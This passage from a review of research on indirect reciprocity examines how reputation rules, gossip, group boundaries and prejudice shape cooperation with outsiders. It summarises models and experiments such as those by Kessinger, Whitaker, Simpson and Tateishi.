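where τ measures how much people gossip between observations. With b at 3, c at 1 and an error rate of 2%, stern judging becomes stable once τ exceeds about 0.2. At that point, the chance that Charlie thinks badly of someone Alice considers good is only 18% lower than if their opinions were independent. But donors then help in only about 60% of encounters, and they need to gossip much more to come close to full cooperation.

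If people gossip only within their own group, members of each group will agree more closely with each other, but the groups may still disagree. This would probably produce the favouritism that Nakamura and Masuda describe. The paper assumes one population in which any two people are equally likely to agree, so its single measure of agreement cannot detect this.

### Judging people by whether they receive help

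Observers could also reach agreement by watching how others treat a recipient. In *Indirect reciprocity with stochastic and dual reputation updates* (2023), Murase and Hilbe allowed an encounter to change the recipient's reputation as well as the donor's. Yukari Jessica Tham and colleagues applied this idea to private opinions in a study published in August 2026. They call their most effective rule for recipients "recipient image scoring". Under this rule, according to Kobe University, observers mark a recipient good if the donor helps and bad if the donor refuses.

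Tham's team tested more than a million combinations of rules and found 61 that were stable and highly cooperative. All 61 update the recipient's reputation in some way. This keeps disagreements from spreading, because everyone who sees an encounter adopts the donor's view of the recipient. In the example of the two villages, if Boris helped Anna, West would correct its mistake about her.

Adding this rule to stern judging could greatly reduce disagreement between the villages' separate records. Suppose observers misjudge 1% of donors and 1% of recipients, and each person is equally likely to be donor or recipient in their next encounter. By the same reasoning as before, the villages would disagree about roughly 4% of people in the long run instead of half.

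But the rule works only as well as donors' reasons for refusing. Suppose that a share f of donors always refuse members of some class because of a label, while everyone else goes by reputation. Observers judge donors by simple standing and recipients by recipient image scoring. Members of the class are discriminators, so they are good after each turn as donor. They remain good after a turn as recipient only if they receive help. If both roles are equally common and nobody makes mistakes, members of the class are in good standing a share 1/(1 + f) of the time and receive help in a share

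(1 − f)/(1 + f)

of their turns as recipient. If a fifth of donors refuse them on principle, they receive help 67% of the time, compared with 80% if observers judged only donors. If half of donors do so, the figures are 33% and 50%. Donors who have nothing against the class account for the difference, because they treat other people's refusals as evidence.

The outcome is worse if nobody records what members of the class do for others, because members then cannot recover from a refusal. Each member stays in good standing until a hostile donor refuses it, and after that everybody refuses it. This happens however few hostile donors there are. Donors also keep their good standing when they refuse these members, since simple standing lets them refuse anyone with a bad reputation. Observers therefore excuse every refusal, even though acts toward the class still officially count.

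Tham similarly warns that judging people by how others treat them could contribute to exclusion and bullying. She says future research should examine whether people actually form reputations this way.

### Distinguishing these cases from deliberate exclusion

A low rate of help to outsiders can have different causes. A better way to identify the cause is to look at how a group judges a member who refuses to help an outsider whom the group's own record lists as good. If the member keeps a good reputation, the group has a double standard. If the member loses it, the group counts conduct toward outsiders, and the low rate of help comes from how outsiders get their reputations. The rate of help is informative only when it is extreme. Outsiders still get help about half the time when groups keep separate records under a single rule, so a group that never helps them is probably doing something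 else.

When separate records cause the favouritism, groups need to share information about individuals. Replacing stern judging with simple standing would also narrow the gap, but it can let unconditional helpers invade when r is low. The Staying rule of Sasaki and colleagues should similarly limit the damage, because observers who consider a recipient bad do not judge the donor. Shared records would not remove a double standard, since everyone already knows about the refusals and accepts them. But they could expose one if members have been justifying their refusals by citing bad reputations that outsiders have only in the group's own record.

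Where stereotypes cause the favouritism, reducing it requires individual reputations that are easy to look up and at least as widely shared as the stereotypes. Making them slightly easier to look up may have no visible effect, because heavy stereotyping can remain stable until the difficulty falls below a threshold. Publishing individual reputations that nobody consults would not give anyone a reason to help.

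If people judge recipients by whether they receive help, members of the refused class can earn back a good name only if observers record what those members do for others. While some donors refuse them because of a label, observers would also have to disregard those refusals when judging the recipient and count them against the donor.

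## Communities that disagree about whether outsiders count

In the models so far, everyone in a group, and usually everyone in the population, uses the same assessment rule. In practice, people often disagree about the rule. Some members of a community may think less of a neighbour who refuses to help a foreigner, while others think less of one who helps.

### Warriors and merchants

*The conflict of social norms may cause the collapse of cooperation* (Matsuo, Jusup and Iwasa, 2014) studies a group whose members follow one of two opposing norms about helping outsiders. Helping an outsider is a betrayal under "Bushido" (the way of warriors) but desirable under "Shonindo" (the way of merchants).

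Every member has two labels, whichever norm they follow. They are an "ally" or an "enemy" under the Bushido standard, and "good" or "bad" under the Shonindo standard. Both labels can change when the member acts as a donor, depending on the act and the recipient's label. Bushido players help allies and refuse enemies, while Shonindo players help the good and refuse the bad. The group also contains unconditional defectors.

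Helping an outsider can set the two sides against each other. When a Shonindo player does so, other Shonindo players approve, but Bushido players consider her an enemy and refuse to help her. If Shonindo players think badly of anyone who refuses to help a good person, they will then turn against the Bushido players, even though these refusals were between insiders.

Matsuo and colleagues find this pattern when members seldom meet outsiders and helpers give up little compared with what recipients gain. Either norm can then sustain high cooperation if most members follow it. When both norms are common, their followers judge each other unfavourably, and the conflict lasts until one norm replaces the other. If the two norms are equally effective, a few unconditional defectors may be able to invade.

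A simpler calculation than theirs suggests why an even split is dangerous. Suppose both sides use stern judging, always disagree about who is good, and meet outsiders too rarely for this to affect payoffs. If a share x of members follow Bushido, they get help only from each other and earn (b − c)x per round. Shonindo players earn (b − c)(1 − x), so the larger side grows. A lone defector is in good standing with each side whenever it last refused someone from the other side. It therefore earns

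2bx(1 − x).

With b = 3, c = 1 and an even split, members of both sides earn 1 and the defector earns 1.5. The defector earns more than anyone else if the smaller side is more than a third of the group. If nine tenths of members follow Bushido, they earn 1.8 and the defector earns 0.54. Defectors benefit from the conflict because each side excuses refusals to help the other, just as a group with a double standard excuses refusals to help outsiders. Here the excuse applies to up to half of all encounters, even if the sides first disagreed about outsiders whom members hardly ever meet.

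*Barriers to Cooperation Aid Ideological Rigidity and Threaten Societal Collapse* (Jusup, Matsuo and Iwasa, 2014) uses a related model to compare value systems that differ in how strongly they favour the in-group and insist on moral consensus. In the simulations, barriers to cooperation help the more rigid systems spread, and a society may become polarized.

### When people can switch groups

People who disagree about a norm may also form separate groups. Kessinger, Tarnita and Plotkin (2022), in *Evolution of social norms for moral judgment*, model a population in which each group keeps its own record of everyone's reputation and may have its own assessment rule. Everyone plays the donation game with everyone else, inside and outside their group. Occasionally, a person compares payoffs with someone chosen at random and may join that person's group, adopting its rule and record.

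With two groups of discriminators, one group almost always absorbs the other. Each group grows if it starts above a certain size and shrinks if it starts below. When both use the same rule, that size is half the population, so the larger group absorbs the smaller one. Its members agree with more people, so they waste less help on those who will not return it.

When the groups use different rules, the smaller one may win. Let g₁₂ be the share of group 1 whom group 2 considers good, and define g₁₁, g₂₂ and g₂₁ in the same way. Group 1 can take over from a minority position if, when the groups are equal in size,

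(b − c)(g₁₁ − g₂₂) + (b + c)(g₁₂ − g₂₁) > 0.

The first term compares the two groups' gains from cooperation among their own members, and the second compares how they do in encounters with each other. If group 2 helps group 1 more often than the reverse, group 1 gains b and group 2 loses c from each extra act of help, which widens the gap between them by b + c.

Of the four standard rules, stern judging is the strongest in this contest. When it competes with simple standing and both kinds of error occur 2% of the time, each group considers about 96% of its own members good. But the simple standing group considers 83% of the stern judges good, while the stern judges consider only 75% of the simple standing group good. With b = 3 and c = 1 and groups of equal size, stern judges earn about 0.16 more per round because they are less generous to people outside their group.

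Stern judging also displaces image scoring from any starting size. It can lose to shunning when b is only twice c, but as shunning spreads, the population passes through a phase in which defectors could invade. One of the leading eight, a rule that closely resembles stern judging, can beat it when b is low. In an earlier model by Pacheco, Santos and Chalub (*Stern-Judging*, 2006), whole groups competed and replaced each other, and stern judging won.

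None of the four rules excludes outsiders by label, but the same reasoning can be applied to a group that does. Suppose two groups are equal in size and members of the first help each other, never help the second, and excuse each other for this. The second group judges everyone by one rule, whichever group they belong to. With b at 3, c at 1 and no errors, the outcome depends on that rule:

- Under simple standing, the second group considers an excluder good whenever the excluder last helped a fellow member, which is half the time. The excluders earn 1.75 per round and the second group earns 0.75, so exclusion spreads.
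- Under stern judging, helping an excluder who has a bad reputation also earns a bad reputation. The excluders can then no longer repair their standing by helping each other. The second group stops helping them, and both groups earn 1.

A group that counts conduct toward outsiders can compete with a similar-sized group that ignores it, but only if it denies that group's members credit for helping one another.

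### More groups, less cooperation

Kessinger and colleagues also model fixed groups that all use the same rule. People now copy the strategies of higher earners, and may become unconditional helpers or defectors. Under stern judging, with b at 2, c at 1 and error rates of 2%, discriminators cooperate more than 90% of the time in a single group and about 70% of the time in two equal groups. They cooperate even less as the number of groups grows, and with enough groups, defectors can invade. If agents meet at random and errors are very rare, Nakamura and Masuda's stability condition for K equal groups reduces to b/c > (K + 1)/2, so a ratio of 3 can support at most four groups.

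Simple standing is much less sensitive to the number of groups. In the same example, defectors cannot invade regardless of how many groups there are, although with five or more, some unconditional helpers coexist with the discriminators.

Cooperation under stern judging recovers if people mostly meet members of their own group, with whom they agree. Kessinger and colleagues find that strong insularity can keep cooperation stable with as many as five groups. Unless encounters with outsiders are more rewarding than those with insiders, insularity also tends to increase over time, because people who are slightly more insular than others earn a little more. Kessinger and colleagues conclude that, without that extra reward for meeting outsiders, a society with many independent moral judges will become either uncooperative or tribal. They suggest that this may help explain the rise of states that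 claim sole authority to judge, though that historical argument goes well beyond what their model can test.

As in the earlier models, stern judging performed poorly when Kessinger and colleagues let people keep private opinions, and simple standing did best. In *Computational evolution of social norms in well-mixed and group-structured populations*, Murase and Hilbe (2024) tested private opinions on a much larger scale by letting 2,080 combinations of action rule and assessment rule compete, including all those that take the donor's previous reputation into account. In a single population of 50, people cooperated less than 20% of the time. In a population of many such groups, where people played only within their group but occasionally copied members of others, almost full cooperation evolved over a wide range of conditions.

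The most successful combination in these simulations was L1, one of the leading eight. Under L1, helping always earns a good reputation, and refusing earns a bad one unless a good donor refuses a bad recipient. Stern judging did badly. Unlike L1, it gives a bad reputation to a good donor who helps a bad recipient. In the Japanese experiments described earlier, participants rated such donors almost as highly as those who helped good people, which favours L1. Murase and Hilbe point out that experiments with infants seem to conflict with this result.

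Murase and Hilbe's model cannot show how L1 would affect outsiders, because no agent in it meets one. But L1's approval of all help is a weakness against the excluding group described above, because excluders could restore their good reputation by helping each other, as they can under simple standing.

### When resources depend on cooperation

*Indirect Reciprocity with Environmental Feedback* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) extends the contest between groups to settings where cooperation affects shared resources, such as fish stocks. A variable n runs from 0 when these resources are scarce to 1 when they are abundant. Helping lowers an agent's payoff by nc. Refusing lowers it by (1 − n)c, because a lack of restraint is more harmful when little is left. The difference, (2n − 1)c, is negative when n is below one half, so helping then gives the higher payoff.

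This net cost replaces c in Kessinger and colleagues' condition for a minority takeover. With b at 3 and c at 1, encounters between groups count twice as much as encounters within them when resources are abundant, and half as much when they are scarce. Abundance therefore favours rules under which a group gives less to the other group than it receives, while scarcity favours rules that sustain cooperation within the group.

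In the full model, resources recover when enough people cooperate and decline when too few do. When b = 2 and cooperation has a fairly strong effect on recovery, stern judging displaces image scoring and shunning from any starting size, but simple standing can still win if it starts with a large enough majority. If cooperation restores resources more quickly, shunning can also survive if it starts with a large majority. In a permanently poor environment, stern judging has little advantage over simple standing. Jiang and colleagues assume here that everyone is a discriminator, so their results do not show whether defectors could exploit the transition between rules.

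### How prejudice spreads by imitation

In these contests, people adopt a group's whole rule when they join it. *Indirect Reciprocity and the Evolution of Prejudicial Groups* (Whitaker, Colombo and Rand, 2018) instead lets the degree of hostility to outsiders evolve. It simulates 100 agents, divided into sub-populations by a fixed trait. Each agent also has a level of prejudice between 0 and 1. Its in-group consists of the agents that share both its trait and its level of prejudice, and all others are outsiders.

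Prejudice makes an agent treat an outsider's reputation as lower than it is. Agents in the model usually come to help those whose reputation is at least as high as their own, so an unprejudiced agent with a reputation of 3 would help an outsider with a reputation of 4. An agent with the same reputation but a prejudice of 0.5 would treat the outsider's 4 as a 2 and refuse.

Each agent has two reputations, one within its in-group and a universal one that outsiders use. The refusing agent's in-group applies the same discount, so it considers the refusal justified and leaves the agent's in-group reputation at 3. The universal reputation takes no account of prejudice, so if it was also 3, the refusal lowers it to 2.

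After every 5,000 games, some agents copy another agent's strategy, including its prejudice, and are more likely to copy those that earned more. Small random changes also occur. Whitaker and colleagues started one set of simulations with five sub-populations and no prejudice. Within 10,000 rounds of copying, prejudice was widespread, and agents mostly met and copied members of their own group. Cooperation rose at the same time, mainly within groups.

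Like the selective exploiters described earlier, prejudiced agents do well because they avoid the sacrifice of helping outsiders and keep their reputation at home. Their success harms unprejudiced agents, who keep helping outsiders but get less help back. Defection then becomes the best strategy in the unprejudiced groups.

Whitaker and colleagues then fixed how often agents met their own group and how often they copied it. The table shows three ways the population reached about 70% cooperation.

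| Encounters within the in-group | Copying within the in-group | Average prejudice |
|---|---|---|
| 0–10% | 50% | 0–0.1 |
| 20–70% | 30% | 0.3–0.4 |
| 80–90% | 90% | 0.6–0.7 |

A high rate of cooperation is therefore compatible with very different treatment of outsiders. Two conditions hold prejudice back:

- **Frequent contact.** When more than about 80% of encounters are with outsiders, agents depend on outsiders for help and need a good universal reputation. Prejudice then lowers their payoff.
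- **Learning from everyone.** When agents copy successful strategies from the whole population, prejudice falls even if they seldom meet outsiders. The outcome also becomes less predictable, and highly prejudiced agents still appear from time to time.

Prejudice is hard to remove once everyone has it, because the first unprejudiced agents find no outsiders willing to help them. Dividing the population into more sub-populations makes recovery easier, since more of the unprejudiced agents are then outsiders to each other and can exchange help, but this worked only when 90% of encounters were with outsiders. Prejudice also spreads more easily when the groups are unequal in size. When Whitaker and colleagues split the agents 90 to 10 instead of evenly, prejudice spread first in the small group, where a successful agent is more likely to be copied, and then reached the large one.

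Less contact may be enough to suppress prejudice under other conditions. In all these simulations the benefit of help was only about 1.4 times its cost, which makes refusing outsiders unusually attractive. Whitaker and colleagues report that prejudice falls when the cost of help is lower. Their definition of a group also matters, because an agent that becomes less prejudiced immediately becomes an outsider to its former companions, whereas a real person who grew more tolerant might keep their friends and influence them. Still, the agents need only compare reputations and copy success, so the model shows that prejudice can arise without complex psychology.

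### The dispute over local and global cooperation

Schnell and Muthukrishna began a 2024 exchange about whether contact with outsiders can protect cooperation on a larger scale. In *Indirect reciprocity undermines indirect reciprocity destabilizing large-scale cooperation* (2024), they argue that people belong to small groups inside larger ones, and that someone can earn a good reputation in the small group through conduct that harms the large one. In nepotism, for example, a family may admire an official who gives jobs to relatives.

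The model divides a population into local groups of equal size. In each round, a person can contribute to a local fund, which benefits only their own group, to a global fund, which benefits everyone equally, or to neither. Each person receives b_g if everyone contributes to the global fund, and b_l if everyone contributes to their local fund. People then meet a random member of their local group and decide whether to help them, which can depend on that member's contributions and past help.

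This second stage is what makes contributing worthwhile. As long as people refuse to help those who did not contribute or who failed to help contributors, a lone defector cannot invade. But people can enforce contributions to either fund in this way. If a whole local group switches from the global fund to its own, its members gain b_l each and lose only b_g/a, their own group's share of what the global fund paid them. They therefore gain by switching if

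b_l > b_g/a.

Suppose there are five groups, the global benefit b_g is 5 and the local benefit b_l is 2. When everyone supports the global fund, each person receives 5. If one group switches to its own fund, its members receive 2 from that fund and still receive 4 from the global one, for a total of 6, while everyone else receives 4. The other groups have the same incentive to switch, and once they all have, each person receives only 2. The more groups there are, the smaller the local benefit needed to make switching worthwhile.

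The change can begin with part of a group. In this example, by Schnell and Muthukrishna's formula, local contributors must make up about 49% of one group if help is worth 2, costs 1 and fails 5% of the time. If help were worth 4, about 24% would be enough.

Other groups can do little about the switch, because they cannot exclude the switchers from the global fund and never meet them in the second stage, where they could otherwise refuse to help them. Gross, Méder and colleagues (2024), in *Indirect reciprocity can foster large-scale cooperation*, replied that the result depends on this restriction. They pointed to their own model and experiment, in which people could also help, or refuse to help, members of the other group.

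That earlier work, *The evolution of universal cooperation* (Gross, Méder and colleagues, 2023), has the same two stages. The model has two groups of four, and a parameter p sets the chance that a person meets a member of their own group in the helping stage. With solid boundaries (p = 1), people who contribute only to their own group displace those who contribute to everyone. With fluid boundaries (p = 1/2), people who contribute to everyone prevail if help is valuable enough and they make up more than half of the population.

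In the model, when help is worth 2.5 times its cost, free-riders dominate under fluid boundaries, whereas local cooperation survives under solid ones. Gross and colleagues suggest that this may explain why some groups restrict contact with outsiders. In further simulations, universal cooperation was more common with large groups than when the same population was split into many small ones.

In the experiment, two groups of four people played 20 rounds. A participant could spend 1 unit to create 2 units for their own group or 3 units for both groups together, and could then spend another unit to give a partner 3 units. Partners always came from the same group when boundaries were solid, but could come from either group when boundaries were fluid.

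| Choice in the first stage | Solid boundaries | Fluid boundaries |
|---|---|---|
| Contribute to everyone | 52% | 73% |
| Contribute to own group only | 37% | 20% |

The rate of free-riding did not differ between conditions, so contact with outsiders mainly changed whom people cooperated with. This change seems to come from the helping stage. Participants were equally likely to help both kinds of contributor when boundaries were solid, but more likely to help universal contributors when boundaries were fluid. In the fluid condition, members of the other group favoured universal contributors especially strongly.

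A small preference of this kind can change the best choice. A contributor gets back 0.5 from a local contribution and 0.375 from a universal one, a difference of 0.125. Since help is worth 3, the universal contribution is the better choice if it raises the chance of receiving help by more than about four percentage points.

The experiment shows that outsiders will use the power to reward, but two features limit what we can conclude from it about excluded classes. First, outsiders had as much to give as insiders and could see what each individual had done. Second, just over half of all choices benefited everyone even under solid boundaries, far more than the model predicted, so participants also had reasons to cooperate besides outsiders' help.

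In *Reply to Gross et al*, Schnell and Muthukrishna (2024) say that they left out help between groups by design. They agree that global cooperation would be more stable if people met outsiders more often than insiders, but consider that condition unrealistic because people mostly live, work and socialize within their local groups. They add that local cooperation also wins in Gross and colleagues' model when insiders meet mainly each other, and describe the two models as complementary. How often people deal with outsiders remains in dispute, and neither model can settle it.

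How much contact is needed also depends on what outsiders have to offer. Suppose that a share s of encounters in Schnell and Muthukrishna's helping stage are with other groups, and that these groups refuse to help a group that abandons the global fund. Its members can refuse them in return. If help is worth b and costs c, switching then loses the group s(b − c), and the global fund is safe from such a switch if

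s(b − c) > b_l − b_g/a.

In the example with five groups, the right side is 1. If help is worth 3 and costs 1, more than half of all encounters must be with outsiders, which fits Schnell and Muthukrishna's view. If help is worth 5, more than a quarter is enough. If it is worth 2, no amount of contact is enough.

The condition also requires that outsiders be able to refuse to help. If they must help everyone, or have nothing the group wants, the group loses nothing by switching, no matter how often its members meet outsiders.

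## Whether people judge the treatment of outsiders

In all of these models, the modeller chooses the rule by which observers judge conduct toward outsiders. Experiments can show which rules people actually use. Some test whether donors behave as if their treatment of outsiders will affect their reputation. Others study observers by asking them to rate donors or by recording whom they reward and punish. Donors and observers may not agree, since a donor can turn an outsider away wrongly believing that nobody will mind.

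### Bounded generalized reciprocity

Toshio Yamagishi and colleagues explain in-group favouritism by a theory called bounded generalized reciprocity. According to this theory, people intuitively assume that members of their own group belong to one system of indirect reciprocity, in which those who help can expect help from others. They do not assume this of outsiders. Tateishi and Imada (2026), in *Social norms and group-bounded indirect reciprocity*, describe two hypotheses that follow:

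- People expect more help from insiders than from outsiders.
- People care about their reputation mainly among insiders.

A donor who thinks this way acts as if others ignored how donors treat outsiders, because the donor expects no credit for helping an outsider and no blame for refusing.

The main rival to Yamagishi's explanation is social identity theory, according to which people favour insiders because the group is part of how they see themselves and they want it to compare well with others. *Preferences and beliefs in ingroup favoritism* (Everett, Faber and Crockett, 2015) describes social identity theory as based largely on preferences, and Yamagishi's explanation as based largely on beliefs about what others will do.

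To separate the two, researchers often use minimal groups, formed from a trivial difference such as whether someone prefers paintings by Paul Klee or Wassily Kandinsky. Members never meet or communicate, so they have no shared history. *Altruism toward in-group members as a reputation mechanism* (Mifune, Hashimoto and Yamagishi, 2010) describes an earlier experiment in which such groups played the dictator game. In this game, one person divides a sum of money and the other must accept the result. People gave insiders more than outsiders only if the recipient would know which group the giver belonged to.

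This result supports Yamagishi's theory, because a simple preference for insiders should not depend on what the recipient knows. But the result may not apply to groups whose members know each other. Mifune and colleagues cite a study of groups that interacted face to face, in which the recipient's knowledge made no difference.

### Whether donors care only about insiders' opinions

Mifune and colleagues tested the reputation hypothesis with a picture of eyes, a cue that had made people more generous in several earlier experiments. They told students at Hokkaido University that the recipient would not know the giver's group, a condition in which favouritism normally disappears.

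In the first experiment, 84 students each divided 900 yen while their computer displayed the painted eyes of a kabuki actor. Of those paired with an insider, 64% split the money equally, compared with 43% of those paired with an outsider. A second experiment, with 140 students in the analysis, added a condition without eyes. Students favoured insiders only when the eyes were on the screen.

The evidence is modest. The interaction between eyes and group was barely significant (p = 0.04), and the eyes did not make students more generous overall. They increased the share of students who gave insiders at least half, but did not significantly increase the average amount insiders received. Mifune and colleagues also could not tell whether students assumed the eyes belonged to insiders, or thought about their own reputation but gave it less weight when the recipient was an outsider.

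Two studies looked for the same effect by comparing individuals. In *A test of the correlation between ingroup favoritism and fear of negative evaluation* (Mifune and Yamagishi, 2015), 92 people played one-shot prisoner's dilemmas. When partners knew each other's groups, participants who were more afraid of being judged badly favoured insiders more. *Trait Negative Reputational Concerns Among In-Group Members and In-Group Favoritism* (Kajiwara, Myowa and Mifune, 2022) found a similar association among 176 people who made hypothetical choices with their reputation at stake.

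Later work has mostly gone against the hypothesis. Tateishi and Imada report that Horita and Hamada failed to replicate the correlation in 2024. They also review several other experiments in which concern for reputation increased cooperation with both insiders and outsiders. One study found that people expect outsiders as well as insiders to gossip about them, but it asked only about gossip on how they had treated insiders.

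The hypothesis that people expect more help from insiders is better supported, and Tateishi and Imada describe the evidence for it as consistent. Favouritism in an experiment is therefore weak evidence that outsiders are excluded from reputation accounting. A participant may help an insider more readily because she expects him to cooperate, while still believing that others would think less of her for mistreating an outsider.

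Researchers call the view that reputation works across group boundaries "unbounded indirect reciprocity". *Reputations for treatment of outgroup members can prevent the emergence of political segregation* (Simpson, Montgomery and Melamed, 2023) supports this view by citing a study of 17 societies, in which people cooperated more with both insiders and outsiders when their reputation was at stake. If that is typical, most donors act as though their treatment of outsiders affects their reputation.

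### How observers rate donors

Tateishi and Imada studied observers, starting from the question of whether people consider the recipient's reputation at all when they judge a donor. In one experiment they review, participants who helped selectively were about twice as likely to rely on the donor's past acts alone as to consider the recipients' reputations too. Keeping track of recipients' reputations may demand too much memory, and Tateishi and Imada reasoned that people might save effort by doing so only within their own group.

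They recruited 604 people in Japan, divided them into Klee and Kandinsky groups, and described a game in which a donor could give money that would be tripled for the recipient. Each participant then judged donors in 16 scenarios, one for every combination of four facts:

- whether the donor was an insider or an outsider
- whether the recipient was an insider or an outsider
- whether the donor gave or refused
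- whether the recipient had given in all of the last five rounds or in none of them.

Participants rated each donor's reputation from 0 to 100. When the donor had given, the recipient's reputation had the largest effect on the rating if both were insiders. This effect was 6.0 points larger than between two outsiders (95% credible interval 3.3 to 8.8), 4.5 points larger than when an insider gave to an outsider, and 7.8 points larger than when an outsider gave to an insider.

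When the donor had refused, group membership made no detectable difference (estimate −1.0 points, interval −3.8 to 1.7). When both people belonged to the same group, donors who refused a good recipient scored about 16 points lower than those who refused a bad one, whether the group was the participant's own or the other.

Donors who refused a good outsider therefore did lose reputation. This counts against the idea that people ignore how outsiders fare, and the effect is larger than the six-point group difference for donors who gave. But the refusals compared were either between two insiders or between two outsiders, so they do not establish how people judge an insider who refuses a good outsider, the case that matters most for exclusion. Observers could hold outsiders responsible for how they treat each other and still excuse members of their own group.

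Participants also said whether they would give money to each donor. The odds that they would were about three times as high for donors who had refused a good recipient as for donors who had refused a bad one, even though participants rated the first group worse. Tateishi and Imada suggest that a recipient who gave five times in a row may have seemed too generous, since other research finds that people in Japan can dislike extreme altruists, but they say they have no clear explanation. The choices were also hypothetical. In the models, a good reputation matters only because it brings help, so an experiment in which lower-rated donors are offered more help cannot confirm that a bad rating would deter anyone.

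### Political parties in a network

Simpson and colleagues directly tested what happens when the record includes or omits the treatment of outsiders. They placed 1,073 Americans in 40 networks of about 27 people and asked them whether they were closer to the Democratic or the Republican Party. Each participant began with links to four or five partners. In each of 18 rounds, participants could send each partner up to 50 units, which the experimenters doubled. Every 1,000 units were worth one dollar.

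Every four rounds, participants could drop one partner and invite someone new. They chose from a list that showed how much each candidate had recently given to others. The experiment had four conditions, with ten networks in each. In the control condition, participants could not see anyone's party, and the score was an average over all of a candidate's partners. In the other three, they could see everyone's party, and the score took one of these forms:

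- **Own party only.** The score covered only how the candidate had treated members of the candidate's own party, so the record ignored conduct toward outsiders.
- **Merged.** One average covered all partners, so conduct toward outsiders counted but nobody could tell it apart.
- **Separate.** Each candidate had one score for treatment of their own party and another for treatment of the other party.

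Social identity theory suggests that separate scores could backfire, because participants might prefer partisans who had given nothing to the other side, in effect blaming people for helping outsiders. Unbounded indirect reciprocity instead implies that separate scores would encourage people to treat both parties well.

The table shows average amounts for the first eight rounds, calculated from Simpson and colleagues' estimates, and how segregated the networks were at the end. A positive segregation figure means that the network had fewer links between parties than expected by chance.

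| Condition | Units given to own party | Units given to other party | Final segregation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parties hidden | 41.1 | 41.8 | −0.07 |
| Own party only | 37.7 | 32.4 | 0.36 |
| Merged | 38.3 | 35.7 | 0.32 |
| Separate | 40.1 | 38.7 | 0.08 |

Participants gave their own party about 5 units more than the other party when the record ignored outsiders, and 1.4 units more with separate scores. The conditions differed from the first round, so Simpson and colleagues think participants saw immediately that they would benefit from treating the other party well. By the end of the game, cooperation was high in every condition and the gap between parties had largely disappeared, but the early favouritism had already shaped who was linked to whom.

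The scores also affected whom people chose as partners. When scores covered only the candidate's own party, participants were 4.2 times as likely to invite a member of their own party as an otherwise similar outsider. The figure was 3.4 with merged scores and 2.6 with separate ones. In the own-party condition, an outsider needed a score 23 points higher, on a scale of 50, to be as likely to be invited. Participants in that condition were also more reluctant than those in the control condition to drop partners from their own party. However, people were about equally likely to accept an invitation from either party, and the inviter's generosity mattered much more than the inviter's party.

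In one experiment, participants inviting someone from their own party preferred those who had been generous to the other party. Helping outsiders therefore improved a person's reputation among insiders, even though the country was politically polarized.

In the models, counting conduct toward outsiders by the same rule as other acts gives donors a reason to help them. But in the experiment, a merged score left the networks almost as segregated as a score that ignored outsiders. Simpson and colleagues argue that merged scores are ambiguous, so people fall back on party. For example, someone who gives 50 units to each of two insiders and 10 to each of two outsiders has an average of 30, the same as someone who gives everyone 30. A member of the other party would receive 10 units from the first and 30 from the second, but cannot tell from their averages which is which.

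Separate scores may not have removed favouritism entirely. Segregation was 0.15 higher with separate scores than in the control condition. This difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.09), but with ten networks per condition the experiment could easily have missed a small effect. Simpson and colleagues report two models of early giving. The remaining gap was significant in one but not in the other, which also controls for what partners had given each other in the previous round.

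The setting also favoured cooperation. As in Gross and colleagues' experiment, outsiders had as much to offer as insiders and could choose whom to deal with. Participants played for money, and one party's gain was not the other's loss. The scores came from exact records, whereas people who gossip might describe the same act differently depending on who did it. Simpson and colleagues doubt that their results would be the same in political arguments on social media, where people are often rewarded for attacking the other side.

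### Punishing those who mistreat outsiders

Observers can also punish mistreatment. They have to give something up to do so, which shows how much the victim's treatment matters to them. *Culture and group-functional punishment behaviour* reports that in most experiments of this kind, people punish most harshly when the victim belongs to their own group and the wrongdoer does not. One of these is a 2006 study by Bernhard, Fischbacher and Fehr of two clans in Papua New Guinea, the Wolimbka and the Ngenika.

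Each game had three players. Player A received 10 kina, the local currency, and decided how much to give to player B, who had nothing. Player C received 5 kina and could spend up to 2 of them to punish A, who lost 3 kina for each kina C spent. Players knew which clans the others belonged to but not who they were. Before learning how much A had given, C chose a punishment for each amount A might give.

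Punishers (C) protected victims (B) much more when the victim belonged to their own clan, whichever clan A came from. Players in A's position expected a punisher from their own clan to be lenient and gave less when they faced one. Exclusion corresponds to the case in which A and C belong to the same clan and B does not, and both results suggest that A had little to fear from C in that case.

This is the clearest evidence that people give less weight to the mistreatment of outsiders, but it does not show that they ignore it. Someone may think badly of a selfish player but be unwilling to pay to punish him, as this experiment required. Observers can deter selfishness through indirect reciprocity without that expense, because a discriminator in the donation game saves money by refusing to help a recipient with a bad reputation.

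Other experiments find that people punish wrongdoers from their own group more than they punish wrongdoers from outside it. *Culture and group-functional punishment behaviour* reports this pattern among Gitanos, as Spanish Roma are known, when they played in mixed groups, and cites similar results from ultimatum games. In an ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum and the other can reject the offer, leaving both with nothing, so the punisher is also the victim. These results show that people may hold insiders to a higher standard, but not that they care less when someone else mistreats an outsider. Both tendencies can coexist, in which case observers give less weight to how outsiders are treated and to how they treat others.

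### When attacking outsiders earns approval

Groups sometimes honour members, such as war heroes, who harm outsiders. This goes further than excusing a refusal to help. In *Intergroup Aggressors*, Otsubo and Yamaguchi (2026) ran three experiments in Japan to find out when groups honour such members.

In the first study, 838 people read about a colleague who sued another company to disrupt its product development, or about a similar act by a member of a university football team. Some read that the two groups were competing, and others that they were not. They rated the aggressor from 1 to 9, then rated someone who had done nothing in the same situation. The table shows the average ratings.

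| Scenario | Groups competing | Attacked the other group | Did nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | no | 3.2 | 5.0 |
| Companies | yes | 4.4 | 4.7 |
| Football teams | no | 4.5 | 4.9 |
| Football teams | yes | 4.9 | 5.0 |

When the companies were not competing, the attack clearly damaged the colleague's reputation. Competition removed most of that damage, bringing participants closer to ignoring the attack, but it did not make him more popular than someone who had done nothing. His ratings rose under competition because participants thought he was trying to help his own group. Whether he could have helped it in some other way did not affect his ratings, contrary to Otsubo and Yamaguchi's prediction.

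An attack on a rival usually both harms the rival and helps the attacker's group. To separate these effects, Otsubo and Yamaguchi designed a game for two teams of five. Each player had 10 points and could spend up to 5 on helping their own team win a bonus and up to 5 on reducing the other team's bonus. In the final experiment, 340 people read the rules of one of three versions and rated a player who had spent 5 points on attack. The average rating was 4.8 when the teams were not competing and 5.1 when they competed but the attack only destroyed points. This difference was not statistically significant. The average rose to 6.3 when the attack transferred the points to the attacker's own team. In an earlier experiment, in which 234 people played the game themselves, competition alone also made no difference.

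Participants rated even players whose attacks brought their team nothing much higher than a player who had kept all 10 points, whose average rating was about 2.5. But they knew that the player who kept everything had given the team nothing, while they did not know how much the attacker had contributed and assumed it was about 3 points. The higher ratings therefore do not show that participants approved of harm for its own sake.

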